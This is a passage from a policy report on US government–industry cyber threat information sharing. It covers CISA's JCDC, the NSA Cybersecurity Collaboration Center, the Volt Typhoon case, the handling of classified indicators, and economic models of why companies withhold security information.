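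Montgomery also said CISA was working at less than half its capacity. That estimate is harder to check than the vacancy rate, and Montgomery helped design the system that the cuts were weakening. He also said that industry leaders canceled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings after DHS suspended the advisory council that gave companies a protected place to meet officials. DHS has since replaced the council with ANCHOR-CI, but JCDC may find it hard to win back companies that have learned to manage without the government.

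### JCDC at the end of 2026

On 26 October 2026, CISA published *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, a ten-page strategy for the next four years. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) found that it largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles. Several of the strategy's objectives describe work that JCDC was created to do, such as joining up the cyber defenses of industry and of state and local governments, coordinating intelligence for critical infrastructure, and modernizing planning and exercises. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that CISA wants to get better at turning intelligence into action and plans to invest in faster alerts.

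JCDC does not appear in any of the objectives that Starks lists. Operational collaboration was more prominent in earlier plans. CISA's *Strategic Plan* (2025), which covered 2023 to 2025, made such collaboration one of the agency's main goals, and CISA's *FY2024-2026 Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* (2025) included an objective to plan, exercise and carry out joint cyber defense operations. The new strategy spreads similar work across its three themes. The change may only reflect a different way of organizing a short document, so it is weak evidence that CISA has downgraded JCDC.

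*CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that acting director Nick Andersen, in an internal memo of 2 November, told senior leaders to concentrate on major threats, widespread vulnerabilities and risky dependencies between infrastructure systems. The memo also sets out the information CISA needs to meet these goals. Companies presumably hold much of it, particularly on which systems depend on each other, so CISA will need something like JCDC, even under another name.

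CISA is promising more collaboration even though it has fewer people. Critics told Starks's publication that the cuts had left many of the areas the strategy emphasizes understaffed. CISA will begin reviewing its services within 60 days of the strategy's release, by 25 December, and will then spend 180 days making changes. It could restore JCDC's staff, fold JCDC's work into other units or leave it as it is. Congress required CISA to have a joint planning office, so CISA can't abolish that function on its own, but it has wide discretion over the channels and membership it built around the office.

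Others are already taking on parts of JCDC's role. In May 2026, companies formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the White House's new AI security task force. Congress required the NSA and the FBI to take part in planning by the office behind JCDC. An industry group can organize companies without CISA's help, but it can't require those agencies to take part in its planning.

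## The NSA Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

JCDC depends on other agencies for intelligence about foreign hackers. The NSA collects much of that intelligence, and since December 2020 it has run an unclassified office for sharing it, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC). The center provides free security services to defense contractors, most of them small, and exchanges findings with about a hundred large companies, such as internet and cloud providers.

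### How a spy agency came to work in the open

The NSA used to pass most of its warnings to companies through other agencies. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which combines its intelligence gathering with its defensive work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). SC Media's *NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center marks a shift in spy agency's public profile* reports that officials soon found many of their biggest problems involved companies, where almost nobody had a security clearance. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, said the NSA normally handled nothing "less than top secret." Its partners all worked on unclassified networks, so he thought the NSA should work on them too. In 2020 the agency put the center in a business park outside its fence (NSA, 2021).

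The NSA also needed information from companies. The law restricts the agency from collecting data on domestic networks, and foreign hackers know this, so they often attack from servers inside the United States, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. National Security Agency Unveils Cybersecurity Center* (2021). The companies that own these servers, or are attacked from them, can see activity that the NSA can't.

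The center has less authority than its list of partners suggests. Matthew Seligman, its technical director, told SC Media that the law largely restricts the NSA to contractors and national security systems, which carry classified information or direct military forces and weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced the 1990 directive and 2022 memorandum on protecting those systems. It makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for those systems and lets the director work with companies to carry out that job, but it doesn't give the NSA a general mission to defend American business.

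A contractor's office network usually isn't a national security system, even if it holds drawings of a weapon. The NSA protects such networks on behalf of the Defense Department, which pays for the services because its information is at risk. Congress has also given the center specific tasks. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, it directed the center to run a pilot on securing the semiconductor supply chain, according to GovWin's *Key Defense Cybersecurity Provisions in the FY 2024 NDAA*.

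### What contractors give and get

Any company with an active Defense Department contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's non-public information, can enroll. For example, a firm with forty employees that makes submarine valves and leaves its IT to an outside contractor could enroll if it held a subcontract. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, a company signs a simple form and picks one or more of four services, which commercial providers help it set up. ("DIB" stands for defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military.)

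Protective DNS is the easiest service for this firm to use. Before a computer can reach a website by name, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The firm sends its lookups to a provider that checks each one against lists of malicious names, including some that the NSA knows only from intelligence. If an employee clicks a link to a listed site in a fake invoice, the provider withholds the address and the page doesn't load. The filter can't stop attackers who connect straight to a numerical address. The provider can see every site name the firm's staff look up, so a cautious firm would ask how long the provider keeps those records and what it passes to the NSA.

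For attack surface management, the NSA's team examines the firm's internet-facing systems as an attacker would and sends a list of problems ranked by urgency. The firm has to let outsiders probe its systems and find time to fix what they report. This basic work addresses a very common way in. Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work with contractors, said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers' favorite entry points are publicly known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025). NSA (2024) describes how the agency found such flaws at several transport companies that carry military cargo, while hackers were already trying to exploit them. The companies responded to the agency's alert within hours, patched their systems and confirmed that nobody had got in.

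Threat intelligence collaboration depends on a company's own analysts. The NSA shares non-public information about attacks on contractors with them over a secure channel, and they search their logs and send back questions and findings. A large aircraft manufacturer can do this every day, but a valve maker with no analysts would get little from it.

The newest service, which the NSA added in fiscal year 2024, is automated penetration testing. A contractor runs software from Horizon3.ai that attacks its internal network, simulating either an outsider or a dishonest employee, and then repeats the attack to check that each repair worked. By August 2025, Bickley said, the software had found 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 contractors, who had fixed more than 70% of them. At one research company, it took five minutes to reach a store of more than three million files, some with very sensitive information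 about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

These results are the best public evidence that the center's services improve security, because they include repairs as well as warnings. They don't show how many of the flaws an attacker would have used. Horizon3.ai also had a commercial interest in the results, and its chief executive expected the program to grow to 1,000 contractors during 2025.

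None of the services requires a company to report a breach to the center, but contractors must still meet any reporting duties in their contracts.

### The large technology and security firms

Helping contractors one at a time is slow, so the center also works with companies whose products run on other people's networks. Morgan Adamski, who then led the center, told SIGNAL Media in *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that a warning to one big security company can protect all its customers, possibly billions of devices.

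When the NSA learns of a new attack, its staff choose the companies best placed to act, based on their abilities, what they can see and whom they serve. The staff then remove anything that would reveal how the agency got the information and send the rest over an unclassified channel, such as Slack, Microsoft Teams or another service the company's rules allow. Some channels connect the NSA to a single company and others to a whole industry. Adamski said that sharing now takes minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, but the NSA doesn't appear to publish response times that could be used to check the center's claim.

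The companies also tell the center about threats they see. In one case from fiscal year 2024, several of them told the NSA that hackers were scanning contractors' networks for a known flaw. The center warned the contractors before it had detected any intrusion, and it and its partners then uncovered more of the servers and methods that hackers backed by China were using. In another case, a security company shared intelligence about an attempt to trick contractors' employees, and the center alerted the targets.

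A software maker can also learn about flaws in its own products. In its first year the center helped disclose five critical flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, so that Microsoft could fix them.

The center also does slower work on shared problems through the Enduring Security Framework, a group of officials and companies that writes guidance on subjects such as software supply chains. As of 2024, the group operated under the advisory council that DHS ended in March 2025, so it too would have lost the council's protection for its meetings.

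### Enrollment, blocking and staffing

The center has published counts of its partners in several forms, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The center opens, with one partner in its early days |
| 2022 | More than 300 industry collaborations in 12 months |
| Early 2024 | About 850 partners, about 100 of them large companies, and 350 channels |
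| May 2024 | More than 1,000 partners |
| End of fiscal year 2024 | More than 1,300 partners and 800 channels, with 1,000 companies enrolled in the contractor services |
| May 2026 | 1,900 private entities |

The 2022 figure comes from ExecutiveGov and the May 2024 figure from the NSA. The latest comes from a speech by Darren Turner, the agency's executive director, which The Record covered in *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. The NSA does not appear to have published an annual cybersecurity report since the one for fiscal year 2024.

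The center grew from 1,300 to 1,900 partners in about 20 months, but it still reaches few of the companies it exists to serve. The NSA puts the defense industrial base at more than 100,000 companies, and Horizon3.ai's chief executive puts it at about 300,000, including subcontractors. Even if all 1,900 partners were contractors, they would make up less than 2% of the lower figure. The center picks some companies by their importance to particular weapons or regions, so it may reach a larger share of critical suppliers.

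The blocking figures are harder to interpret. In fiscal year 2024, the center's program blocked over 3.4 million threats for more than 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, and the NSA credits its own indicators with 3.2 million of those, or 94%. This suggests that the NSA's intelligence adds a lot to what commercial filters would catch, although the NSA doesn't say how many of its indicators were also on commercial lists. One infected computer can also generate many blocks. A malicious program that looks up its server every ten minutes makes about 52,600 attempts a year, so 61 such programs could account for all 3.2 million.

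The NSA shrank while the center was adding partners. The agency shed about 2,000 people in 2025, according to three unnamed sources in Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That would be about 5% of its workforce, which a 2024 Maryland state document puts at roughly 39,000 civilian and military employees. No public figure shows how many of those who left worked at the center. The Cybersecurity Directorate also went about a year without a permanent head. In June 2026 the NSA filled that post and chose Bruce Jones, a career official, to lead the center. Turner said the center and the AI Security Center were at the forefront of the agency's work, so the center's standing in the NSA seems secure, though its staffing is unknown.

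### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case of the NSA and companies combining their findings is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that got into the networks of US critical infrastructure. The hackers avoided malware where they could and used administrative tools that come with Windows, a technique called "living off the land." They also sent their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Ordinary indicators were of little use against them because defenders often had no malicious file to fingerprint, and the hackers had plenty of other routers to use if one address was blocked.

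The NSA credits the group's discovery jointly to itself and its industry partners but does not say who noticed what first. Adamski said in general terms that comparing the NSA's intelligence with companies' data lets the agency identify attackers sooner.

On 24 May 2023 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint advisory. Microsoft released its own findings the same day, describing activity since mid-2021 against targets in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The advisory listed the commands the hackers had used and explained how to look for them in a network's logs. This advice was hard to apply because someone has to distinguish the hackers' commands from the same ones run by administrators for ordinary reasons.

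The advisory led to further discoveries. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malware from hundreds of American routers that the group was using. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and others warned that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war with the United States. They had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. Also in 2024, the center helped a partner discover that the group was targeting an American cybersecurity company that supplies software to the military.

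The case supports the idea behind the center, since neither the NSA nor any one company seems to have had all the information. It also shows the arrangement's limits, since some of the intrusions began before the center existed and continued for more than two years after it opened. Publicity didn't end the campaign either. Rudd (2026) told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that US forces were still countering Chinese efforts to burrow into critical infrastructure and prepare for an attack.

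### How the center differs from JCDC

CISA and the NSA both signed the Volt Typhoon advisory, and a large cloud provider may well deal with both JCDC and the center, which offer companies different things.

| | CCC | JCDC |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Defense contractors, and large firms that can protect many networks | Critical infrastructure organizations, and firms with expertise and a useful view of threats |
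| Legal basis | The NSA's duty to protect national security systems, and its work for the Defense Department | A 2021 statute creating a joint planning office in CISA |
| Access to intelligence | The NSA's own, once its staff have made it unclassified | Whatever the NSA, the FBI and others agree to contribute |
| Main reason to join | Free services and non-public warnings | Contact with other companies and agencies during an attack |

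The valve maker has an incentive to join the center because it gets a working filter within days, even if it never shares anything. A similar firm in JCDC would mostly receive emails. The center can decide which of the NSA's findings to release, whereas JCDC has to ask for their release. But the center has little to offer a hospital or a city water department with no defense work, and JCDC is open to both.

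Reporting an attack to the center carries the same legal risk as reporting it to the FBI, because the 2015 Act generally bars lawsuits only if the company has sent the indicator to CISA first.

The Defense Department has two other programs of this kind. UNDER ADVISEMENT is Cyber Command's voluntary exchange with more than a hundred companies. Rudd says it helps network owners remove intruders and helps the command act against the same hackers, so a company's tip may contribute to a military operation. The Defense Cyber Crime Center receives contractors' mandatory breach reports. It produced 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators in 2025, according to its *DC3 Annual Report 2025* (2025), and it also offers contractors a confidential search for flaws in their public websites. A contractor that suffers a breach may therefore have to report it to one Defense Department office while asking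 another for help.

### An agency that also exploits flaws

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and both jobs depend on flaws in software. If it tells a manufacturer about a flaw, it protects everyone who uses the product but loses a way into its targets' computers. It also buys flaws from private firms to use in later break-ins, according to Nextgov/FCW's *New NSA-powered AI tool would help industry optimize cyberdefense testing* (2024). Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, and the NSA's deputy director used to run its hacking operations. A software company might reasonably wonder whether it is dealing with the agency's defensive side or its offensive side.

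A leak in 2017 showed the risk of keeping software flaws secret. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Windows for years before someone stole its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or spies used it to spread WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The NSA replies that it discloses most of the flaws it finds, and points to the Exchange flaws and others that the center has reported to software makers. In 2015 it said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. But that percentage gives every flaw equal weight. The flaw behind WannaCry would have been a small part of the undisclosed remainder, and an agency could disclose nine in ten flaws while keeping the most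 powerful ones.

The NSA shares the decision about whether to disclose a flaw with other agencies. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to both the manufacturer and the public must submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A board representing about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, then weighs the flaw's intelligence value against the harm it could do. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether a fix is possible. It votes if it can't agree, and reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

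This is a real check, since the board includes departments with no interest in hacking. But it is weaker because the NSA runs the board's secretariat. The charter also recognizes that agreements with private companies or foreign governments can restrict disclosure, which could keep a purchased flaw secret. The results are mostly secret too. A government report released in 2025 said that officials disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in earlier years, but it didn't say how many they were keeping.

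The valve maker has little to fear from this conflict, because the NSA wants the submarine designs to stay secret as much as the firm does. The conflict is sharper for a software maker that tells the center about a flaw it hasn't yet fixed. If it shares the flaw under the 2015 Act, the government may use it only for the purposes the Act lists. Those include cybersecurity but not foreign intelligence, and officials could argue that breaking into a hacker's computer serves cybersecurity. The safest course is to fix the flaw first or share only what customers need to defend themselves.

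If the company refused to join, the NSA could still find or buy flaws in its products, and the company might hear about attacks later than if it had joined. The greater drawback of joining may be damage to the company's reputation, particularly with foreign customers who remember the Snowden disclosures. More companies will also face this decision. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a June 2026 executive order directs the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix software flaws, and gives the NSA a part in it.

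## Getting classified intelligence to companies

The NSA can add a classified address to a defense contractor's filter, but its collaboration center does little for hospitals or banks. Intelligence useful to most companies starts in classified reports they can't read. Officials can share it in several ways, but each one delays the warning, removes its explanation or limits it to a few people.

### Why an address can be secret

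Anyone on the internet can connect to a server, so when its address is classified, the secret is usually how an agency found it. One purpose of the NSA's interception and hacking is to identify the infrastructure that adversaries use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018).

In the first example, the group that attacked the bank had rented a dozen other servers, which an agency knew about from intercepted messages. The group expects defenders to find the server it used against the bank. But if hospitals suddenly block twelve servers that it hasn't used yet, it will suspect that somebody is reading its messages, and it can change how it communicates as well as where it rents servers. Ziring and Thomas, who were both technical directors at the NSA, call this a dilemma in *Using Classified Intelligence to Defend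 Unclassified Networks*. They warned that using secret intelligence to defend ordinary networks may expose the source, and the agency may then lose its access.

The addresses that would help defenders most are often the riskiest to release. The bank found the first server without help, so releasing that address reveals little. No company can find the other twelve servers until the group uses them.

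The 2015 Act leaves this problem in place. Section 103, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, required officials to write procedures for promptly sharing classified indicators with people who hold security clearances, but only in ways that protect sources and methods. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued the procedures with DHS, DOD and DOJ as *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). Under these procedures, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence keeps control of its classification. DHS OIG found that CISA does not originally classify the information it shares, so CISA, the agency that deals most with companies, has to ask other agencies for permission.

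### Tear lines and declassification

Suppose the NSA puts the twelve addresses in a top secret report. The quickest way to share them is a tear line, a section written so that readers can detach it and release it at a lower classification. The full report might quote the intercepted messages and name their sender, while the tear line might contain only the addresses and a warning that a criminal group plans to send fake invoices to American hospitals.

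ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, generally requires a tear line in any intelligence report that contains threat information, but with large exceptions. The tear line may leave out information that a foreign government supplied under restrictions, as well as sensitive compartmented information, which includes much of what the NSA intercepts. A tear line can also be classified. It may only bring a top secret report down to secret, which doesn't help a hospital whose staff lack clearances.

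If the NSA leaves the addresses out, another intelligence agency can request a tear line that includes them. The NSA generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if there is an immediate threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the NSA's director and then to the director of national intelligence. Seven days may be too slow, because the group may abandon an address within the week. The hospital can't use this procedure itself, and it wouldn't normally know there was anything to request.

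An agency can also declassify the information, or remove enough detail to make it unclassified. The FBI did this on a large scale after September 2012, when attackers began flooding American banks' websites with junk traffic. Demarest (2014) told senators in *Cybersecurity* that the FBI and DHS had given the banks thousands of addresses of attacking computers, and that the banks used them to limit later attacks. From April 2013 to July 2014, the FBI also sent 34 alerts with declassified indicators for about 115,000 compromised systems. The attackers' addresses were probably easy to release because they were already in the logs of every bank under attack.

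According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, the Treasury told its own inspector general that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that it often came without context once those agencies had declassified it. A hospital given only a list of internet addresses can't tell whether a match means thieves or spies, or which machines to check first. The Treasury at least has staff who can ask the originating agency for more.

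The wait can also be much longer than a week. Representatives of one non-federal organization told GAO, Congress's audit office, that the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after its discovery (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2023).

### Briefing people who hold clearances

Instead of making the information less secret, officials can give it to company staff with security clearances.

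| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private-sector clearances DHS authorized | 256 | 396 |
| Active private-sector clearances DHS maintained | 1,819 | 1,991 |
| Private-sector clearances the FBI authorized | 12 | 19, with seven still under investigation |
| Classified indicators and defensive measures CISA shared with companies | 2,315 | None |

These numbers are small compared with the 316,000 organizations that, by one estimate, CIRCIA's reporting rule would cover. Even if every active DHS clearance in 2024 had belonged to a different organization, fewer than 1% of those organizations would have had anyone to send to a classified briefing. A clearance at a large cloud provider matters more than most, though, and CISA officials told DHS OIG that they had enough clearances. But Transportation Department officials told GAO that some classified briefings were open only to operators with cleared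 staff.

Giving more people security clearances is difficult. As the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in 2018, many infrastructure companies have foreign owners, which counts against them under the clearance rules. Many chief executives won't submit to a background check, and DHS has to pay for each clearance it grants.

A clearance also doesn't free its holder to use the secrets they hear. Suppose the bank's security chief learns the twelve addresses at a classified briefing. Typing them into the bank's firewall would put classified information on an ordinary network, and asking the firewall's engineer to do it would disclose them to somebody without a clearance. The chief can order closer monitoring of administrators' accounts but can't explain why, so busy staff may not treat the order as urgent. In Via Satellite (2022), Kevin Coggins, a board member of the space industry's ISAC,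 compared this to advising neighbors to put a lock on the front door without telling them about the threat.

Agencies have the same trouble with their own networks. The Commerce and Justice departments couldn't use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no means of transferring the data. Officials had raised this problem in an earlier joint report. The Justice Department also lacked the facility clearance to receive some information, according to CyberScoop. CISA and other agencies had planned by 2023 to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held on classified systems, according to GAO. The latest joint report, which covers 2023 and 2024, still lists the transfer problem.

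Briefings are more useful for conveying context, because an executive can act on context without repeating it. In spring 2010, US officials told technology executives at a classified session, "We can turn your computer into a brick," according to KUNC's *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012). A chief executive who hears that can raise the security budget without disclosing the warning. This may explain why DHS authorized 55% more clearances in the same year that CISA stopped sharing classified indicators.

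### Access for a day

The FBI's clearance figures understate how many people it briefs, because it can also grant short-term access after an abbreviated background check. In April 2013 it gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances for a video briefing on "who was behind the keyboards" in the attacks on their websites, according to Carrier Management (2013). Demarest counted about 36 classified briefings on those attacks over 17 months. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland, agency heads can also release classified information to people who would not normally be eligible.

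Intelligence officials gave satellite executives temporary clearances in 2022, after Russian military hackers knocked out much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network at the start of the invasion of Ukraine. Coggins called the clearances unprecedented, though the FBI had done much the same for the banks in 2013.

Short-term access removes the wait for a clearance, but the people briefed still can't pass on what they hear, and the briefing can miss most of the potential victims. Researchers at Sentinel Labs found that the malware in the Viasat attack could work against many kinds of devices, so companies far outside the space industry had reason to worry. "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry," Niv David, a cybersecurity director at Ericsson, told a panel that included the briefing's organizers.

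The banks were in a better position because the FBI briefed their executives on the attackers and also provided declassified addresses that their engineers could block.

### The classified feeds and their closure

With a classified feed, a cleared provider uses classified intelligence to protect customers without showing it to them. The Defense Department started a pilot of this approach in May 2011. Over the previous decade, intruders had taken terabytes of data from defense contractors' networks, according to DVIDS, the department's media service. The NSA gave internet carriers signatures, or patterns that identify malicious code, and the carriers used them to protect contractors.

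A Carnegie Mellon University study of the pilot, commissioned by the department, found that the carriers could be trusted with the data and that companies with weaker defenses could benefit most. But the early signatures were "stale when deployed," and in many cases they stopped only what the companies could have blocked themselves, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*.

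DHS offered other industries a similar service called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. By 2021 any US organization could buy it from AT&T, Lumen or Viasat, according to CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021). The provider could block lookups of malicious site names, filter email and watch for suspicious traffic. It could have checked a hospital's traffic against the twelve addresses even if nobody at the hospital had a clearance.

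The Council on Foreign Relations attributed the slow uptake partly to the service being a "black box" that never showed companies what it had blocked or why. A blocked connection often means that a computer inside the company is already infected, so staff need to know about it. The traffic monitoring available by 2021 did send alerts, though presumably without the intelligence behind them.

CISA closed the service in December 2023, along with EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which detected and blocked attacks on civilian agencies' networks. The agency had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted." CISA doesn't appear to have published the costs or the successes, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. It is plausible, though, because a classified service needs secure equipment and cleared staff even if it has few customers, and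 this one shared its indicators with only a small number of companies.

The closure is better evidence against this delivery method than against the intelligence itself. The NSA's filter for contractors also uses secret sources, and the agency says its own indicators accounted for most of the threats it blocked for one group of suppliers. CISA replaced EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated with an unclassified filter for civilian agencies, but it doesn't appear to have replaced the service for companies. Of the seven departments and offices in the joint report, only the Justice Department shared classified indicators with companies in 2024.

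The Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program avoids part of the problem by bringing companies' data to the intelligence. Sensors at the edge of participants' networks collect this data, which analysts compare with what the intelligence agencies know. The analysts can then tell a utility about a match without revealing the rest of the classified intelligence. But a utility learns about a malicious server only after its network has had contact with it, and the utility has to let outsiders examine its traffic.

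### Warnings now or sources later

Companies want the government to release intelligence faster, arguing that they can often act on very little information. A hospital, for example, can block an address without knowing who found it. In Nextgov's *Government Isn't Sharing Cyber Threats As Promised, Private Sector Says* (2017), industry representatives said the 2015 Act had made it easier to send information to the government but had done less to help companies receive it. Daniel Nutkis, who ran the security group HITRUST, argued that companies would benefit greatly even from information with most identifying details removed.

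The agencies argue that a protected source can produce many more warnings. If the intercepted messages reveal a new set of servers every month, releasing one list could save several hospitals now but leave all of them without warning for the rest of the year. The list would also soon be useless. In Federal News Network's *White House seeks to shed the risk-averse cyber information sharing culture*, Andy Ozment, then a White House cybersecurity official, said that information can lose its value when officials share it too broadly, because adversaries learn of it.

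This argument is strong only if the agency eventually uses the source to warn someone, or if the source serves a more important purpose, such as following a war. It is weakest when an attack is about to do serious harm, or when many people could have found the same address.

The agencies probably keep too much secret, because the agency deciding whether to share intelligence is harmed if it loses a source but not if a company is breached. A hospital that gets no warning may never learn that the government could have given one. The government's 2016 procedures for notifying the targets of an attack allow officials to choose "No Notify" if a warning would endanger an operation. Officials must record their reasons, but the procedures contain nothing about telling the target afterwards.

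The Council on Foreign Relations proposed a classified network for critical infrastructure companies, modeled on one for defense contractors. It accepted that clearing many more people would increase the risk of leaks. The network would deliver reports faster than briefings do, but somebody would still have to transfer malicious addresses from the classified network to unclassified firewalls. CISA's later experience with classified indicators also counts against the idea. The Council also proposed letting these companies help set intelligence priorities. This addresses the problem that companies often find the intelligence irrelevant, because the attackers who target government agencies may not be the ones who target them.

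Companies can make some secrets safer to release by reporting what they find. Once the bank tells CISA about the first server, officials can warn every hospital about it and attribute the discovery to an unnamed company. If the group then uses one of the other twelve servers against a company that reports it, officials can release that server's address too, with less risk that the group will suspect someone is reading its messages.

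## Why companies withhold information even when protected

A bank that tells CISA about a server its attackers used may protect a hospital from the same attackers. The hospital won't pay for the warning and may never learn who sent it. The bank bears the cost of sending it and any trouble that follows. The 2015 Act removes some of that trouble, and economists had described much of the rest by 2005.

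### When sharing pays for the company

A company that considers only its own interests will share a piece of information if

g > h + p × L

Here g is the gain the company expects for itself, which might be a useful reply or a later warning from someone else. Handling the report costs h in analysts' and lawyers' time. The chance that the report exposes the company is p, and the resulting loss is L. Exposure could mean a leak to a journalist, questions from a regulator or a lawsuit.

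The figures below are invented to show how the bank might decide.

| | Without the Act | With the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own expected gain (g) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Handling cost (h) | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss if exposed (L) | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Total expected cost (h + p × L) | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Decision | Withhold | Withhold |

The $1 million loss consists of $300,000 from lawsuits over the sharing, $200,000 from lawsuits over the break-in, $200,000 from dealing with regulators and $300,000 from customers who leave. Of these losses, the Act removes only those from lawsuits over the sharing. It also halves the handling cost in this example, because the lawyers have less to check. The Act's limits on how regulators use shared indicators might reduce the loss a little further, but a regulator can still investigate the break-in.

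Now suppose that 200 other companies would each save $1,000 by blocking the server. Sharing would be worth $205,000 in total and would cost the bank $8,000. The bank still withholds, because $200,000 of the benefit goes to others and isn't part of g. The gap between the bank's interest and society's is even wider than these figures show, because a customer who moves to a rival bank is a loss to the first bank but not to society.

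A liability shield can still determine whether a company shares information when another factor also changes. If the bank could halve the chance of exposure, its expected cost would fall to $4,500 with the Act, and it would share, but without the Act the cost would be $7,000 and it would withhold the information.

### Free-riding when sharing is safe

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that companies may withhold information even if sharing costs nothing and exposes nobody. In their model, each of two firms decides how much to spend on security (x) and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share (θ, between 0 and 1). Firm A tries to minimize its expected breach losses plus its spending:

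P(x of A, θ of B × x of B) × L + x of A

P, the chance that attackers breach company A, falls when A spends more on security or when company B shares more. The formula for P doesn't include the fraction of its knowledge that A shares, so A gets no direct benefit from sharing. Sharing indirectly hurts A, because once B can use A's knowledge, B spends less on security and has less knowledge to share with A.

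In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million if it were alone. The paper's equations then give these results:

| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Both share half | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Only B shares half | $5 million | $10 million |

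Each firm's breach risk is the same in every row, so only the spending matters. If both firms share, each saves a third of its budget, but A saves even more by using B's knowledge and giving nothing back. B then spends as much as it would alone, so even a tiny handling cost would make it stop sharing. Both firms end up spending $10 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share without an added incentive.

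They also found that sharing doesn't always improve security. If an outside body could force firms to share, each firm's total expected costs would fall, but some firms might cut security spending so much that breaches became more likely.

The paper proposes charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' breach losses and paying each one a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then treat the other members' losses as its own. To set the payments, the group would need to know each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affects its risk. No real ISAC is likely to have this information, and few companies would join a group that billed them for a competitor's breach.

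Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. But their model doesn't explain why some companies did share.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives a possible reason. In its model, firms compete for customers. Sharing creates "leakage costs," because customers may leave if word of a breach gets out, and these costs rise faster the more a firm shares. But customers may also trust a firm more when they know it works with others on security. In the model, firms share nothing if sharing puts customers off, and only part of what they know if the gain in trust is large enough.

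Even under favorable conditions, firms share less than would be best for society, because each ignores what its rivals gain. An industry body that coordinates firms gets them to share more, but still too little, because it ignores what customers gain.

The two models differ mainly in whether customers reward sharing. A security vendor can improve its product by learning from competitors, so its customers have a reason to care whether it shares information. Few people choose a phone company based on whether it shares information with CISA. Security vendors therefore probably behave more like the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, and phone companies more like those in the earlier model.

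Shared information sometimes leaks. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, in January 2003. It complained that CERT had passed the company's findings about software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors.

### The reasons that agencies and lawyers report

The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General lists several reasons why companies withheld information in 2023 and 2024, even though the Act was in force throughout both years. The evidence is secondhand because it comes from federal agencies describing what they thought companies believed.

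The Justice Department said that some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to cause business and regulatory trouble. Some also think that sharing could jeopardize their ongoing operations or raise antitrust problems, even though the Act had by then exempted this kind of sharing for eight years. The exemption covers only work on threats. When analysts from two rival companies discuss an attack, they may also start discussing which security products each company plans to buy and at what price, and a lawyer who isn't in the room can't rule that out.

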